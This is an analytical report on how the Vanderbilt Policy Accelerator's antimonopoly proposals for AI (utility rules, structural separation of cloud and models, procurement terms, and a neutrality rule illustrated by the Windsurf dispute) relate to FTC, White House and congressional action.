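# The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's influence on progressive and neo-Brandeisian AI policy

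## The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, Ganesh Sitaraman and the antimonopoly school

The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator for Political Economy and Regulation (VPA) is a policy centre at Vanderbilt University's law school in Nashville, Tennessee. Its staff write proposals on airlines, banking, public grocery stores and, since October 2023, artificial intelligence. They argue that government should treat the chips, data centres and models behind AI much as it once treated railways, telephone networks and banks, and that it should also own some AI capacity. Several prominent figures on the American left hold similar views, including Senator Elizabeth Warren and Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) from 2021 to 2025. It is hard to establish how much of that agreement VPA caused, because its director once worked for Warren and drew on Khan's scholarship.

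### Origin, money and staff

American Kahani's *Indian American Ganesh Sitaraman to Lead Policy Accelerator for Political Economy* reproduces the university's 28 February 2023 post announcing the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (VPA). The formal announcement, Vanderbilt Law School's *Vanderbilt Announces Creation of The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator*, describes a six-million-dollar effort that draws on Discovery Vanderbilt, the university's programme for new research and teaching. VPA states in *Our Approach* that it aims to bring proposals "from infancy to maturity and periphery to centrality", so influencing policy is part of its purpose.

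VPA may also have outside funding from Economic Security Project, an advocacy group that campaigns for guaranteed income and against monopoly. The group started a fund for public options in February 2024. Its *Building the Public Options Field* (2024) lists VPA's AI work among the fund's "investments and partnerships", alongside support by the group's Californian affiliate for a state-run cloud. The group's press release, *First Dedicated Fund to Invest in Public Options* (2024), lists VPA as a partner, not a grantee, so it is unclear whether VPA received any money. Kindora's *Economic Security Project*, a profile drawn from tax filings, shows a $222,000 general-support grant from the group to Vanderbilt University in 2025, with no mention of VPA.

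Ganesh Sitaraman, a law professor who joined Vanderbilt in 2011, directs the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator. His official biography there, *Ganesh Sitaraman*, lists three posts with Elizabeth Warren: policy director of her 2012 Senate campaign, senior counsel in the Senate (no dates given), and senior adviser on her 2020 presidential campaign. He also sits on the board of *The American Prospect*, a progressive magazine, and is a senior fellow at the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party.

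In 2025 VPA took on several people who had just left the Biden administration. Vanderbilt Law School's *Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator Expands Leadership Team, Welcomes Senior Fellows* names Asad Ramzanali, former deputy director and chief of staff at the White House's science and technology office, as director of AI and technology policy. Erie Meyer and Stephanie Nguyen, both former chief technologists of the FTC, joined as senior fellows, as did Reed Showalter, a former White House competition adviser. Meyer and Nguyen have since left, according to VPA's *Leadership and Staff*.

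VPA describes its work as "cross-partisan", and its list of advisers partly supports this. They include Oren Cass of American Compass, a conservative think tank; Julius Krein, founder of the journal *American Affairs*; and the head of the progressive Roosevelt Institute. One senior fellow, Joel Thayer, also holds a post at the America First Policy Institute, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *New Senior Fellows Join Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator*.

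### Antimonopoly and the consumer welfare standard

Since about the late 1970s, American courts have judged mergers and business conduct mainly by whether they are likely to hurt consumers, usually through higher prices, lower output or worse quality. This test is called the consumer welfare standard, and the lawyer Robert Bork gave its best-known defence in *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978). A company that grows dominant while keeping its prices low is hard to challenge under this standard.

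The neo-Brandeisian, or antimonopoly, school rejects the consumer welfare standard as too narrow. It takes its name from Louis Brandeis, a Supreme Court justice from 1916 to 1939 who thought that very large firms endangered self-government as well as fair prices. Lina Khan made the modern case in a 2017 article, *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox*, which argued that Amazon could charge shoppers little and still gain power over the merchants who depended on it. Defenders of the standard reply that courts can measure prices and output, whereas a general concern with "power" gives judges and officials no clear limit on when to intervene.

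VPA's AI work belongs to this school, though it relies less on antitrust suits than the word "antimonopoly" might suggest. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Tejas Narechania, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and Sitaraman define antimonopoly tools as policies that address the economic, political and social drawbacks of monopolies and oligopolies (markets with one seller or a few). Antitrust is one such tool. VPA first published the paper in October 2023.

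The authors put more weight on what they call the law of networks, platforms and utilities, an old body of rules for transport, communications, energy and banking. Sitaraman, Morgan Ricks, Shelley Welton and Lev Menand had revived it as a field of study in a 2022 casebook, which Vanderbilt Law School called the first on the subject in a quarter of a century. VPA's first project grew out of that book.

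Utility law and antitrust differ mostly in timing. Suppose a cloud company overcharges a start-up that competes with one of its products. Under antitrust law, the start-up or a government agency has to wait for the harm, sue, and perhaps litigate for years to win a judgment that binds one company. A utility rule on pricing would already apply to every cloud company before the start-up opened its account. Narechania and Sitaraman add that courts have narrowed the relevant antitrust doctrines over forty years. They want antitrust enforcement to continue, but don't expect it to be enough in a sector that tends towards concentration.

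Regulators who make rules in advance risk guessing wrong about a young industry. Narechania and Sitaraman answer the common complaint that AI moves too fast to regulate by arguing that its products change quickly but its supply chain stays fairly stable. They also argue that waiting gives the leading companies time to entrench themselves in markets and in politics.

### The AI tech stack

That answer depends on a description of the supply chain, which the authors call the AI tech stack. The long paper and its shorter companion, Sitaraman and Narechania's *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, both divide the stack into four layers.

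The bottom layer is hardware, chiefly graphics processing units, chips that perform many calculations at once. Nvidia designs most of those used for AI, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the machines that print the smallest circuits, and they cost $150 million to $200 million each.

Cloud computing comes next. Providers run warehouses of servers that customers rent over the internet, and the leading ones are Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. A new entrant needs enormous capital. Customers find it hard to leave because their engineers know one system and providers may charge "egress fees" for moving data out. Some businesses have said they would not switch even for a 20 percent discount.

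The model layer has three parts. Developers collect and clean data, train a model on it, and offer access, either by letting others download the model or by keeping it private and taking requests through a programming interface. The top layer consists of the applications the public uses. In the authors' example from 2023, a question typed into ChatGPT went to the model GPT-4, which ran on Microsoft's cloud, using chips that Nvidia designed and TSMC made.

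Ramzanali (2026), in *After the AI Crash*, gives newer figures for three of the layers.

| Layer | Sitaraman and Narechania, October 2023 | Ramzanali, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Nvidia: 80–95% of graphics chips for AI. TSMC: 58.5% of contract chipmaking (2022) | Nvidia: up to 95% of AI chips |
| Cloud | Three firms dominate; no figure | Amazon 29%, Microsoft 20%, Google 13%; 63% together, allowing for rounding |
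| Models | No figure | Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% of revenue; 88% together |
| Applications | No figure | No figure |

The newer numbers should be treated with some caution. Ramzanali's figure for Nvidia comes from a June 2024 news article, so it is little help in judging change since then. The shares for models come from a report on business use of AI published by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. The cloud figures are the strongest evidence of stability, because the 2024 version of the paper put Amazon above 30 percent and Microsoft near 20 percent, close to Ramzanali's figures.

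Sitaraman's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, from early 2025, called the model layer "more competitive" than the layers below it and described the Chinese company DeepSeek as matching or beating American models with a fraction of the resources. Three companies can take 88 percent of revenue while the lead passes between them and newcomers catch up. At least on this evidence, the case for utility rules is stronger for chips and cloud computing than for models.

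### Why parts of AI might count as a utility

Sitaraman and Narechania make the comparison because chips, computing power and models are inputs that other businesses need and few people want for their own sake. They add that these inputs cost a great deal to build and get cheaper per customer as a provider grows. They also quote the computer scientist John McCarthy, who suggested in 1961 that computing might one day become a public utility like the telephone system.

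Narechania had gone further in a 2022 article, arguing that machine learning can be a natural monopoly, a market that one firm serves more cheaply than several could. Part of the argument is that the first successful application collects data from its users, which improves its predictions and attracts more users, who supply more data. A later rival lacks that data. Training costs add to the problem. Meta used about $25 million worth of Nvidia chips to train one of its early LLaMA models, and the authors argue that many fields may end up with only one or a few foundation models (general models that developers adapt to particular uses).

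The obvious objection is that anyone can download a freely available model and build on it. Narechania and Sitaraman reply that such models still depend on somebody's chips and, at scale, usually run on one of the big clouds. The models' owners also keep some control. Meta's licence, for example, required its approval for applications with more than 700 million users. This reply is good on chips and cloud computing but weaker on the model layer, where a cheap, capable model gives developers an alternative.

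They fear high prices, copying of customers' products, and self-preferencing, where a company favours its own business over a rival that depends on it. TSMC, for instance, gave Apple priority during a chip shortage. They also fear harm to national security if one factory or cloud fails, wider inequality, and the political influence that comes with great wealth. Much of this is prediction. They concede that it is "not obvious" that ASML has abused its position, and many of their other examples describe what a company could do.

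### The tools

The October 2023 brief sets out what government might do at each layer.

- Structural separation bars a firm in one line of business from owning another. The authors' main candidate is the cloud: a provider could rent out computing power but could not own models or applications that compete with its customers. Enforcement is simple, because a regulator only has to check what the company owns. Ramzanali turned the idea into a detailed plan in 2026.
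- A neutrality, or nondiscrimination, rule lets a company own both businesses but makes it treat outside customers as it treats its own divisions. Equal prices have to be part of the rule, or the company could open its service to rivals at a price none of them can pay. The regulator has to watch conduct continuously, which is harder than checking ownership.
- Interoperability rules make competing systems work together. The model is the rule that lets telephone customers keep their number when they change provider. In AI, a developer might train a model on one company's cloud and run it on another's.
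- Licensing requires a company to get approval before it enters a market, as airlines and nuclear plants must. The authors suggest it for safety, and to prevent the wasteful overbuilding that bankrupted railways. It sits awkwardly with the rest of the list, since a licence can also keep out new competitors.
- A public option is a good or service that government provides at a set price alongside private ones, such as parcel post. For AI the authors propose public cloud computing and public data. Later VPA papers use the wider term public AI, for computing power, data or models that government owns or runs for public use.

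They also ask officials to consider competition when they subsidise chip factories or buy AI systems, so that public money does not strengthen the market leaders.

A company that owns several layers may be able to make them work better together. Separation can lose this benefit, which neutrality rules preserve, and Narechania and Sitaraman accept that regulators must weigh it. The brief allows for one case in which chips and cloud computing stay under common ownership but are separated from the layers above.

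### What came before VPA

Few of these tools were new in 2023. Sitaraman and the Yale law professor Anne Alstott had made the general case for public provision in *The Public Option* (2019), from which the brief takes its definition. In November 2019, Sitaraman and two co-authors argued in *The New York Times* that AI was too important to leave to Google and Facebook alone. Narechania and Sitaraman cite that article as one of a few earlier suggestions of a public option for AI.

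The brief cites Khan on separation. In *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (2019), Khan traced how American law had kept railways, banks and telephone companies out of neighbouring businesses, and proposed the same for dominant online platforms. Warren's presidential campaign published a similar plan in March 2019, which would have barred platforms with global revenue of $25 billion or more from owning businesses that trade on them. Sitaraman advised the campaign, though his official biography does not connect him with the plan.

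Up to its launch, VPA continued to draw ideas from some of the same people and offices that it is supposed to have influenced. For its evidence on the cloud, the 2023 paper relies repeatedly on a House antitrust investigation that ended in 2020, on which Khan had worked as counsel. It also cites an article on competition problems in generative AI that FTC staff published in June 2023, under Khan. Its acknowledgments include Tim Wu, who had advised President Biden on competition, and Matt Stoller, a leading antimonopoly writer.

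### How influence might show

The most direct evidence of VPA's influence is a policymaker crediting its work. Khan did so at a VPA conference in June 2024, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *FTC Chair Commends Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator Initiative for Research on Policies*. Praise from a guest at VPA's own event, publicised by Vanderbilt, is weaker evidence than an official naming a decision that the research changed.

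A close match between texts can also be evidence of influence if VPA's came first and the two share something distinctive, such as an unusual definition or the same set of exceptions. A shared belief in breaking up large technology companies would be very weak evidence, since Khan and Warren had both argued for it in 2019.

If both sides drew on an earlier source, they may agree closely without either having influenced the other. Even use of the four-layer stack is not enough by itself to show VPA's influence, because the authors based their account of the stack on industry analyses and took their diagram from one that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz published in January 2023.

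## The Biden administration, Lina Khan's FTC and government purchasing of AI

VPA published its first work on AI on 10 October 2023. It consisted of the long paper by Narechania and Sitaraman, the shorter companion brief, a separate paper on government staffing and an opinion poll. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was already holding a series of closed meetings on AI called the AI Insight Forum, and President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October.

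In the staffing paper, Sitaraman and the VPA policy analyst Ramsay Eyre proposed a US Artificial Intelligence Service that would send specialists to agencies that wanted to use AI. An agency with no AI specialists has to hire consultants, who will probably run their systems on the cloud of Amazon, Microsoft or Google. The service was modelled on the US Digital Service, a team of technologists that the Obama administration set up after its health insurance website failed. In a Politico op-ed, reproduced as Foreign Policy for America's *The Government Can ‘Get It Right’ on AI* (2023), Sitaraman and Eyre added that Congress could merge the existing technology offices, which together had about 400 employees, under a Senate-confirmed director.

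### The October 2023 poll

VPA commissioned the poll from SSRS, a research firm, which questioned 1,006 people by phone and online between 8 and 11 September 2023. The margin of error was 3.5 percentage points. Economic Security Project's press release, *New Poll* (2023), reports that majorities in both parties supported each of the main proposals.

| Proposal, as the press release words it | Support |
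|---|---|
| Prevent Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta from controlling the AI industry | 75% |
| Break up the big AI companies, so that they don't control the entire sector | 68% |
| Regulate the three big cloud companies as public utilities | 76% |
| Run a public cloud to compete with theirs | 73% |
| Build a public cloud for AI researchers instead of paying big technology companies | 81% |
| Create a team of government AI experts | 77% |

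These are paraphrases, but several include an argument for the proposal, such as that a break-up would stop a few companies from controlling a whole sector. Only one reported question included an opposing argument. It described outsourcing as an alternative to "big and bloated" government, and 62 percent still wanted the government to have its own experts. That is 15 points below the support for a government team, although the two questions were not identical. The press release mentions no question about what a public cloud would cost. The poll is decent evidence that these ideas appeal to people who hear the case for them, but much weaker evidence of what voters would think after a campaign against them.

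### Briefings and the Senate forum

On 25 October VPA and Economic Security Project held a public conversation between Sitaraman and Chris Hughes, co-founder of Economic Security Project. Senator Warren and Ken Buck, a Republican congressman from Colorado, attended. According to Economic Security Project's *Antimonopoly in the Age of AI* (2023), the speakers recommended structural separation, nondiscrimination rules and a public option for AI. Sitaraman gave Hughes and his group much of the credit for how many people now understood antimonopoly tools.

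Vanderbilt Law School's *VPA Helps to Chart the Future of AI Governance in Washington* reports that VPA's team also briefed staff at the White House, the FTC and Congress at about the same time. It gives no names and doesn't describe what anyone did afterwards. A photograph beside it shows Sitaraman with Warren and Rohit Chopra, who then ran the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. VPA clearly had access, though it had little need to win it from Warren, for whom Sitaraman had worked on and off since 2012.

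Sitaraman took part in Schumer's forum on 8 November. *Statement of Ganesh Sitaraman* (Sitaraman 2023), written for that session, condensed the October brief into five pages and made some of its proposals more concrete. Cloud companies would have to accept all customers at uniform, published prices. Licences might require cloud and model companies to check who their customers are, as banks must, and could keep foreign owners out of parts of the industry. Applications might have to register with the model or cloud they use, so that officials could trace a dangerous one.

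He also told senators that cloud computing and models were essential utilities, like electricity. By early 2025 he would be more cautious about models.

### The FTC's work on AI competition

Khan's FTC had raised most of VPA's concerns before VPA published anything on AI. In March 2023 the FTC asked for public comments on cloud computing, including how much parts of the economy relied on a few providers and whether customers could negotiate their contracts. In May, Khan warned in *The New York Times* that dominant companies could use their control of computing power and data to shut out or discriminate against rivals. *Lina Khan says that decades-old lessons from IBM could guide the way* (Bove, 2023) reported that week that Khan was looking to the government's past treatment of IBM for guidance on AI.

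In the June 2023 article that Narechania and Sitaraman cite, FTC staff named data, skilled workers and computing power as the inputs a newcomer needs. They warned that a company selling both cloud services and AI products might favour itself and its partners, and that cloud providers could lock in AI developers with high egress fees. They also described a tactic of releasing software openly to attract users and closing it later.

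Other advocates were also pressing the FTC. That spring, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, former FTC officials at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argued that the agency could act on AI under existing law, according to the institute's *Experts say AI poses extinction level of risk*. VPA therefore more plausibly borrowed the diagnosis than originated it.

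The FTC took its main step after VPA's briefing, in January 2024, when it ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Alphabet to hand over documents about three partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. FTC staff published their findings a year later in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

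By then Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. Much of this money went back to the investors, because the developers had promised to spend it on the investors' clouds. Anthropic had committed at least $4 billion to Amazon and $3 billion to Google. The investors also received equity, a share of revenue and varying rights to consultation or exclusivity. Under one agreement, the developer could not release a new model itself before offering it on its partner's cloud.

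The staff identified three areas to watch.

- Cloud companies might limit other developers' access to computing power or skilled workers. One company wrote internally in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods.
- Developers might find it hard to leave. OpenAI agreed to move to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019 and seems to have been still moving 17 months later. Chips add to the difficulty, since software written for one company's chips may not run on another's.
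- Cloud companies could learn their partners' secrets and use them in competing products. One planned to train its own models on its partner's output.

VPA had written about all of these dangers except the competition for skilled workers, and the FTC staff described the industry using the same four layers as VPA. But the staff credited the framework to the FTC's own technology summit of January 2024, and the published report, which has many redactions, cites neither VPA nor its authors. The staff proposed no separation or utility rules and wrote that a full analysis could use traditional antitrust tools, whereas VPA's central argument is that those tools are not enough.

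The report was also more cautious than VPA's papers. The staff made no finding that anyone had broken the law and did not try to measure the effect on competition. Two Republican commissioners voted to publish it and called its description of the AI stack useful, but the *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) dismissed the areas to watch as speculation from a quick study of only three deals. The Lexington Institute's *FTC Investigates AI Collusion* went further and concluded that the FTC had found nothing. That is unfair, because the study was meant to describe contracts and revealed several terms the public had not known about. Ferguson's narrower complaint is harder to answer, because the staff had no evidence from developers and customers outside the three partnerships.

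Ferguson became FTC chair under President Trump a few days later. The agency continued to follow the subject, and in April 2026 Law360's *FTC Focus* (2026) quoted it as "very carefully monitoring" the inputs to AI. Warren and Senator Ron Wyden also wrote to Google and Microsoft in April 2025 to ask whether their deals with Anthropic and OpenAI broke antitrust law.

### Khan's praise and the limits of the FTC's powers

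At VPA's June 2024 conference, Khan called its work on AI "so enormously useful". Vanderbilt Law School presents the remark as evidence of VPA's impact on the agency, but Khan's explanation was about public debate. She said it had taken 15 years for anyone to discuss utility-style rules for the previous generation of internet companies, whereas with AI the discussion had begun at once. In the remarks Vanderbilt quotes, she does not connect VPA to the January 2024 orders or to any other FTC decision.

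The FTC could not have carried out VPA's main proposals on its own, even under a chair who agreed with every VPA paper. The agency can demand documents, challenge a merger, and sue a company for unfair methods of competition. If it wins, it may be able to make that company sell a business or change its conduct. But only Congress could bar every cloud provider from owning an AI developer or set terms of service for the whole cloud industry. Sitaraman's statement to the Senate forum therefore asked Congress to consider such rules.

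The FTC claimed some power to make competition rules, and in 2024 it used that power to ban most non-compete clauses, which stop workers from joining a rival. A federal court in Texas struck down the ban that August, holding that the FTC had no authority to issue it. Any general FTC rule on competition in AI would have faced the same challenge.

### The executive order's competition clause

Biden's October 2023 order had pointed to that power when it encouraged the FTC to consider using its existing authority, including rulemaking, to "ensure fair competition in the AI marketplace". The order came 20 days after VPA's papers and only days after its White House briefing, which left little time for either to shape the text. The clause also fits a policy older than VPA, since Biden had signed a broad order on competition in 2021.

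On 4 December 2023, Tech Oversight (2023) and ten other groups wrote to Lael Brainard, director of the White House National Economic Council, saying that the order did not do enough about monopoly. They asked the administration to explore structural separation, nondiscrimination and public options. Sitaraman and Hughes had recommended the same three tools six weeks earlier, and Economic Security Project, their co-host, signed the letter. VPA's influence is plausible, but the letter does not cite its work. The letter's source on the danger of monopoly in AI is a report by the Open Markets Institute, another signatory.

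The FTC never issued a competition rule for AI. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term.

### Rules for buying AI

The government can avoid some of these obstacles through purchasing, because a buyer can set contract terms without a new law. The federal government spent more than $92 billion on information technology in 2021. Its reported use of AI more than doubled between 2023 and 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a study by the GAO, Congress's audit office.

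*Promoting Competition in Federal AI Procurement* (Eyre 2024) set out VPA's plan for using this buying power. Its main proposal was a nondiscrimination clause that would bar a cloud company from charging an agency more for computing power to build a model than it charges its own model developers. Eyre suggested that companies might accept the clause willingly, since most would deny that they discriminate. A contract binds only the winning bidder, but if every bidder has to promise equal treatment, the promise could become standard across the industry.

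Eyre also wanted agencies to use several cloud providers, ban egress fees, keep government data separate from other data, and stop contractors from using it to improve their own products. Eyre noted that Google's waiver of egress fees, announced in January 2024, covered only customers who applied for it and closed their accounts. An agency could immediately write these terms into a single contract. A presidential order would apply more widely, but the next president could cancel it. A change to federal purchasing regulations or a new law would last longer.

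Parts of this plan were already in draft government policy. In early November 2023, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had published a proposed memo on how agencies should use AI. Eyre quotes the memo's passages on competition, lock-in and data, and presents several of VPA's proposals as ways to carry them out. Here the White House influenced VPA, at least at first.

OMB issued the final memo in March 2024 and asked the public for advice on purchasing. OMB's *Request for Information* (2024) explains that the executive order already required OMB to bring agency contracts into line with the memo within 180 days. So M-24-18, the purchasing guidance OMB issued that autumn, would have appeared without VPA. It covered transparency, incident reporting, data management and biometric systems, according to FAS's *A National Guidance Platform for AI Acquisition*. OMB also told agencies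 to guard against dependence on one vendor.

The Trump administration replaced M-24-18 in April 2025 but kept some of the same aims. *Warren, Schmitt Renew Bipartisan Fight for More Competition* (2025), from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, points out that the new guidance encourages agencies to avoid lock-in and to keep government data from training commercial models. Both aims were in the November 2023 draft, and that draft explains them more simply than VPA's paper does.

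Warren and Eric Schmitt, a Republican senator from Missouri, had meanwhile written a bill on Pentagon contracts, the Protecting AI and Cloud Competition in Defense Act. They introduced it in December 2024 and again in May 2025, when Sara Jacobs, Pat Fallon and Chris Deluzio introduced a House version. Its main contract terms apply to AI and cloud companies that make at least $50 million a year from the Defense Department. The table compares the draft memo, as Eyre quotes it, with VPA's paper and with the bill, as Warren's office summarises it. A dash means the quotation or summary contains no such term.

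| Issue | White House draft, November 2023 | Eyre, February 2024 | Warren–Schmitt bill, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors favouring their own products | Agencies may act against it | Prefer or require vendors that promise equal treatment | – |
| Using several clouds | – | Require it | Consider it, unless infeasible or a danger to national security |
| Egress fees | – | Ban them, at least in federal contracts | – |
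| Rights to government data | Keep enough rights to avoid lock-in | Contractors return data to the agency | Government keeps exclusive rights |
| Training on government data | Consider terms that forbid it without permission | Forbid use beyond the contracted product | Forbid use without the department's permission |
| Storage of government data | Consider terms against unauthorised disclosure | Keep it separate from other data | Appropriate protections on vendors' systems |
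| Studying the market | – | One study of interoperability, by the federal standards agency | A report on AI competition every four years |

The bill and VPA's paper overlap most on data, but the White House draft had addressed that subject first. The multicloud term is the most likely to have been borrowed from VPA, but the Pentagon had its own reasons for it. It had abandoned JEDI, a cloud contract with a single vendor, and then divided the work among several companies, an episode that Eyre cites as a lesson. The summary includes neither the nondiscrimination clause nor the ban on egress fees, the two terms that would have pointed most clearly to VPA.

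Warren's office does not mention VPA in its announcement of the bill. It lists endorsements from the Open Markets Institute and from Economic Security Project Action, an affiliate of VPA's partner. As of 3 August 2026, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed the bill as "Introduced" in both chambers.

### Officials who joined VPA

Some of the closest links between VPA and the Biden administration formed after the administration ended. Stephanie Nguyen, who joined VPA in 2025, had been the FTC's chief technologist and led its Office of Technology, whose staff wrote the January 2025 report. The FTC (2023) thanked Nguyen for work on the March 2023 cloud inquiry, and Nguyen also contributed to the June article on generative AI. All of this came before the move to VPA, so Nguyen brought experience from the FTC to VPA rather than the reverse.

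Erie Meyer held the same FTC post in 2021, then moved to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau under Chopra and stayed there as chief technologist until early 2025. Meyer joined VPA in 2025.

Asad Ramzanali, who still runs VPA's AI work, worked in Congress before moving to the White House. He was legislative director for Anna Eshoo, a Democrat whose House district covered much of Silicon Valley, according to ProMarket's *Asad Ramzanali*. He has since also worked with VPA's more conservative fellows. He and Joel Thayer argued that the appeals court reviewing the Google search case should consider how the company's search monopoly had funded its position in AI.

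## Structural separation and neutrality rules in Congress

In 2025 VPA began drafting bills that would impose separation and neutrality rules on whole layers of the AI industry. It regarded an act of Congress as the most direct route, though it accepted that lawsuits or agency rules could achieve something similar. Its October 2023 brief had included a few paragraphs on separating cloud computing from models and applications. Sitaraman and Narechania expected that cloud companies would then focus on improving their cloud services, because they could no longer grow by moving into their customers' markets. Researchers at the AI Now Institute had also discussed separating the cloud about two weeks before the brief was published, and the Open Markets Institute took up the idea in May 2025.

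### From a cloud bill to a "Glass-Steagall for AI"

*How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali 2025) includes a sample bill for structural separation. The bill would bar companies that rent out computing power from owning AI models, AI applications or finished software that runs on the cloud, starting one year after it became law. A 25 percent shareholding would count as control. A smaller stake would also break the rule if it gave the cloud company sensitive information or a say in strategy, which might well cover Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic. The separated companies could not share directors or staff.

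The bill would also impose neutrality rules on cloud companies, banning egress fees, volume discounts and the free credits they use to attract start-ups. VPA wants these rules as well as structural separation because a cloud company with no AI business could still favour its biggest customers. One drawback is that small developers would lose the free credits. Other clauses would make it easier to move data between clouds, bar foreign adversaries from owning American providers, and require providers to check who their customers are.

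Ramzanali exempted private clouds, meaning data centres that a company runs only for itself. Meta could therefore have kept training models in its own data centres. He accepted this gap because companies of every size own servers, and a rule covering all of them would be hard to administer.

Six months later Ramzanali dropped the exemption in *After the AI Crash*, published on 26 March 2026. The paper proposed that no company developing AI models, or software that uses AI, should own data centres, chip businesses, cloud services or the energy plants that supply them. Such a company could still buy computing power from an independent provider. The rule is one of many reforms proposed for Congress to pass after a financial crash in AI. Others would end state subsidies for data centres, expand unemployment insurance and ban advertising based on surveillance.

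He named the rule after the Glass-Steagall Act, four sections of the Banking Act of 1933. Commercial banks take deposits and make loans, while investment banks issue and trade securities. Before the Depression one company could do both, and congressional investigators concluded that this had helped spread the collapse. The act made bankers choose one business or the other, so J. P. Morgan & Co. split into JPMorgan, a commercial bank, and Morgan Stanley, an investment bank. Congress repealed the core of the law in 1999. Some people think it would have prevented or softened the 2008 crisis, which is doubtful at least for Lehman Brothers, an investment bank of the kind that Glass-Steagall allowed.

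Ramzanali sees a similar mixing of businesses in AI. Profits from search, online shopping and office software pay for data centres, and suppliers invest in their own customers. Nvidia, for example, owns part of OpenAI, which depends on Nvidia's chips, so some of Nvidia's sales come from money that Nvidia provided. If OpenAI got into trouble, its suppliers would lose orders just as their shares in it lost value. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle planned to spend about $700 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, up from $127 billion in 2021. Ramzanali argues that independent chip and cloud companies would have much less reason to subsidise AI, and that developers would have to persuade outside investors instead.

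He worked out what the rule would mean for several companies.

| Company | Would have to give up | Would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Google Cloud and its chip, energy, network and data-centre divisions | Software, including search and AI models |
| Amazon | Common ownership of its shop and its cloud; the cloud company could hold no shares in Anthropic or OpenAI | Two companies: the cloud with its chips and data centres, and Amazon.com with its AI agent |
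| Microsoft | Azure, with its data centres, chips and energy business | Software |
| Nvidia | Dozens of investments in AI developers | Chip design |
| OpenAI | Data-centre ventures such as Stargate; shares in AMD, a chip designer, and CoreWeave, a cloud company | Models, its coding tool and its start-up fund |

Ramzanali does not list Meta, but it would presumably have to sell the data centres that the cloud bill let it keep. The rule could also cover many smaller companies, because he sets no minimum size. Read literally, it would bar a hospital group that writes its own AI scheduling software from owning a server room. A real bill would need exemptions, and each one would make the rule harder to enforce.

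His precedent from the computer industry is also weaker than he suggests, because it better supports a rule against bundling than a break-up. Under pressure from antitrust suits, IBM began selling software separately from its machines in 1969, and an independent software industry grew up. But IBM kept making both. The Justice Department sought a full separation but dropped the case 13 years later.

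Separation is the easier rule to enforce, but a regulator must still decide which products to separate from which, and Amazon's cloud alone has more than 350. The 2025 bill therefore requires the federal standards agency to publish a list of common cloud product categories within six months.

### Neutrality and the Windsurf dispute

The Glass-Steagall rule would let OpenAI keep both its models and ChatGPT, so an independent developer would still be buying its model from a competitor. Ramzanali thinks it may be too early to separate models from applications, because companies are still inventing products that combine the two.

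In *AI Neutrality*, Ramzanali and Rajan (2026) propose a rule for the relationship between AI developers and the companies that build on their models. Their main example is Windsurf, a start-up whose software writes and reviews code, using a version of Anthropic's Claude by default. By April 2025, Windsurf had annualised revenue of $100 million and OpenAI was negotiating to buy it for about $3 billion. In early May, the press reported a deal. Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it would cut off access to some Claude models. Some frustrated users left for Windsurf's competitors.

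An Anthropic spokesperson said the company was reserving capacity for lasting partnerships, and co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Ramzanali and Rajan point to another possible motive, Anthropic's own coding product, Claude Code. In the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Net Neutrality for AI*, a shorter version of the argument, they grant that some people might see refusing to help a rival as normal competition. The conflict of interest over Claude Code is more troubling, but they show only that Anthropic had the incentive, not that it acted on it.

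OpenAI never completed the purchase. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and other leaders in a $2.4 billion deal, and Cognition, another coding company, bought the rest of the company. The cut-off had ended by November 2025, when Windsurf offered more than 20 models and its default was based on Claude.

Ramzanali and Rajan's sample law would forbid "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" between similarly situated customers. The wording comes from the Communications Act of 1934, which governed telephone companies. A regulator deciding a complaint would ask whether the two customers were alike in the ways that matter, and then whether the provider had a good reason to treat them differently. A provider could charge more for faster service if it offered that service fairly to everyone.

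The law would also ban some practices outright. A model provider could not:

- require customers to buy an unrelated product in order to get access to a model;
- favour companies it owns, has invested in or works with when computing power is short;
- charge customers for switching models or for using several at once;
- use private information from a customer's application to compete with it.

Providers would have to publish their prices, service policies and grounds for refusing a customer. They could still refuse foreign adversaries and people under sanctions. Ramzanali and Rajan also want an exception for fraud and security threats, but they wrote only that a provider need not "protect against" such activity. They presumably meant that a provider may protect against it.

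A neutrality rule would address some conflicts that the Glass-Steagall rule does not. OpenAI's start-up fund has invested in Harvey, which makes legal software using OpenAI's models. OpenAI could keep that investment under either rule, but a neutrality rule would stop it from giving Harvey better terms than it gives similar legal start-ups. The neutrality rule would do little to reduce financial risk, though, because Nvidia could still invest in OpenAI and sell it chips.

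Ramzanali and Rajan say that their rule would have protected Windsurf. It probably would have, though Anthropic could have argued that a start-up about to join OpenAI is not similarly situated to other customers, or that a shortage of computing power justified cutting off access. A regulator would have to examine contracts, capacity and motives. Windsurf knew that it had lost access, but a customer that received slightly slower answers than the provider's own product might never find out.

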